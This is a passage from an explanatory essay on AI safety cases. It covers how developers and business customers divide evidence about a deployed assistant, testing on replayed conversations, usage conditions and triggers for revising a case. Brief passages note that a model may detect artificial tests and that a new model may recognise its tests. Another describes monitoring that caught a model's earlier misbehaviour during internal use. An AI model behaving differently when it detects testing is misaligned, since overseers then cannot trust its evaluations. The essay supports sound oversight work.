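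Some harms have no such limit. A customer might mention a smell of gas while complaining about a bill, and the assistant might answer only the complaint. A simple filter could send any message containing "gas leak" to emergency staff, but it would miss "the kitchen smells of rotten eggs". Safety would then depend on the model recognising the danger, which tests on 300 refund requests don't measure. The company should either test the assistant separately on many descriptions of leaks or keep it away from such messages.

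The company's evidence also applies only to the version of the model it tested. If the developer replaces the model overnight, the payment limit still works, but the results of the leak tests may no longer hold. The company therefore needs notice of updates, as the hospital with the stroke software does. It also needs time to repeat its tests and a list of known failures. If EU law makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, it will also need this information to comply.

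### What a developer can argue about uses it cannot see

The developer may see the messages that pass through its service, but not what a customer's payment software does afterwards. It has even less information when customers run a copy of the model on their own computers.

A developer can test models on samples of past use. OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations, then has different models continue the same conversations. For tasks that involve tools, another language model simulates the tools' replies, using records of the original session. This method covers a wide range of real work with few resources. But the model being tested may detect that the replies are artificial, and past conversations cannot include products that customers have yet to launch.

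The developer can also put conditions on use and mark them in its argument as operational claim points. If its case assumes that a person approves large payments, the developer has to tell customers so and explain why. A sentence in the terms of service is weak support for that assumption, because the developer cannot visit thousands of companies to see whether they comply. Building the condition into the service would be better, for example by making the model's payment tool wait for a person's approval. This would not cover customers who write their own payment tool, so the case would have to treat them separately.

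Even two good arguments can conflict. Suppose the developer tested that its model refers emergencies to human staff, and the energy company then instructs the assistant to resolve every complaint without involving staff. The developer's tests were sound and the instruction is harmless for a billing complaint, but the combination could leave a gas leak unreported. A safety case contract between the two companies would expose the conflict if it recorded that the developer's claim depends on its customers allowing the model to refer people to staff.

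### When the case has to change after release

In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues set conditions for when a case expires. They allow for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and from software built around the model, and for a limited amount of further training, measured as a share of the computing power used to train the original. Once the model exceeds these allowances, the developer has to write a new case.

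These conditions are easier to apply than a general promise to review the case after significant changes. The computing power is easy to measure, provided the developer adds up successive rounds of training. If the allowance were 10 per cent, four rounds of 3 per cent would exceed it, though no single round would. Improvements from customers' own software are much harder to measure, because they happen outside the developer's view.

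OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that risk assessment may continue after deployment and draw on monitoring of released models. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European code of practice for general-purpose AI. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that, under European rules, the company commits to consider at least every six months whether the safety reports for its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk. These reports serve legal requirements and need not be full safety cases, but a safety case could use the same triggers for revision.

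Internal use can also prompt changes to the controls. In July 2026 OpenAI described testing a new monitoring system before putting a model back into internal use. The company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The test is good evidence that OpenAI had dealt with failures it knew about, but much weaker evidence about new ones, because the company chose the situations after seeing what went wrong in them.

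OpenAI has started using AI agents to look for unknown failures by inventing situations that might make a model misbehave. It plans to make this a core source of evidence for its safety cases. It also accepts that evidence about one generation of models may not be enough for the next. A developer that reuses an old safety case therefore has to show, for each important test, that the new model would not recognise it as a test.

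Customers have some of the information that should trigger a revision. The developer will not learn that the energy company has raised its refund limit from £50 to £5,000 unless the company reports the change or it appears in messages the developer can see. The developer could ask customers to report any new tool that can spend money, control equipment or change records, and compare those reports with the uses its safety case assumed.
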